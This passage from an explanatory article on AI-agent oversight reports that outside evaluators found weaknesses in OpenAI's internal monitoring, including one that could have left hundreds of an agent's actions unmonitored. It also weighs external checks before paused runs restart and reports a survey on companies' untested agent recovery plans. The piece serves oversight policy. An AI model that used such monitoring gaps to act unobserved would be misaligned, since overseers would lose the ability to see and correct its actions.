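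Outside evaluators could help. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine its internal monitoring. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several weaknesses, one of which could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. They studied the system as it was on 21 July or earlier, and OpenAI had restored access to the long-running model by that date. If they examined the monitor behind that decision, the replay test had missed something important.

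Two people found these weaknesses in three weeks, which is a good argument for giving outsiders access. But the terms of their access were restrictive. Staff accompanied them on site, OpenAI received the full 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. OpenAI told the pair that it had repaired the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

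In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give independent evaluators access similar to employees', according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*. Anthropic plans to work with METR on an independent review of its incidents. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intend to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

These plans would give outsiders more information but not the power to delay a restart. Letting them veto the restart of every paused experiment might be impractical, since there are many workloads and few qualified evaluators. It would be more practical to require an outsider to check the repairs before the largest runs resume and publish whether they work. Until there is a requirement like this, critics are largely right that developers judge their own readiness.

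### Companies that haven't practised

Ordinary companies have less experience stopping and restarting agents. *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan* (Faye, 2026) reports on a survey of 25 technology and security leaders by theCUBE Research. Nineteen had agents in production, and none of those nineteen let agents take high-risk actions without human involvement. But only four of the 25 had tested how they would handle an incident involving AI, and eleven said they could not fully reconstruct what agents had done across different systems.

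Even if theCUBE Research had chosen the 25 at random, four out of 25 would be compatible with anything from about 5% to 36% of such companies. The firm did the research for the AI Cybersecurity and Resilience Summit, whose organisers and speakers have a reason to emphasise that companies are unprepared. The answers also describe what leaders believe about their companies, and some who reported no gaps may never have looked for any.

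Still, it is worrying that these companies rely on people to approve risky actions when Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous ones they saw. Dave Vellante, chief analyst at theCUBE Research, compares the situation to older recovery plans, in which companies tested switching to a backup but not switching back.

A company can practise switching back to an automated agent at little expense. When work is slow, it could pause its invoice agent, have a colleague pay one of the waiting invoices by hand without entering it in the ledger, and ask a clerk who doesn't know about the payment to clear the queue. The payment service would be in test mode, so a second payment would show up in the results without costing the company money.
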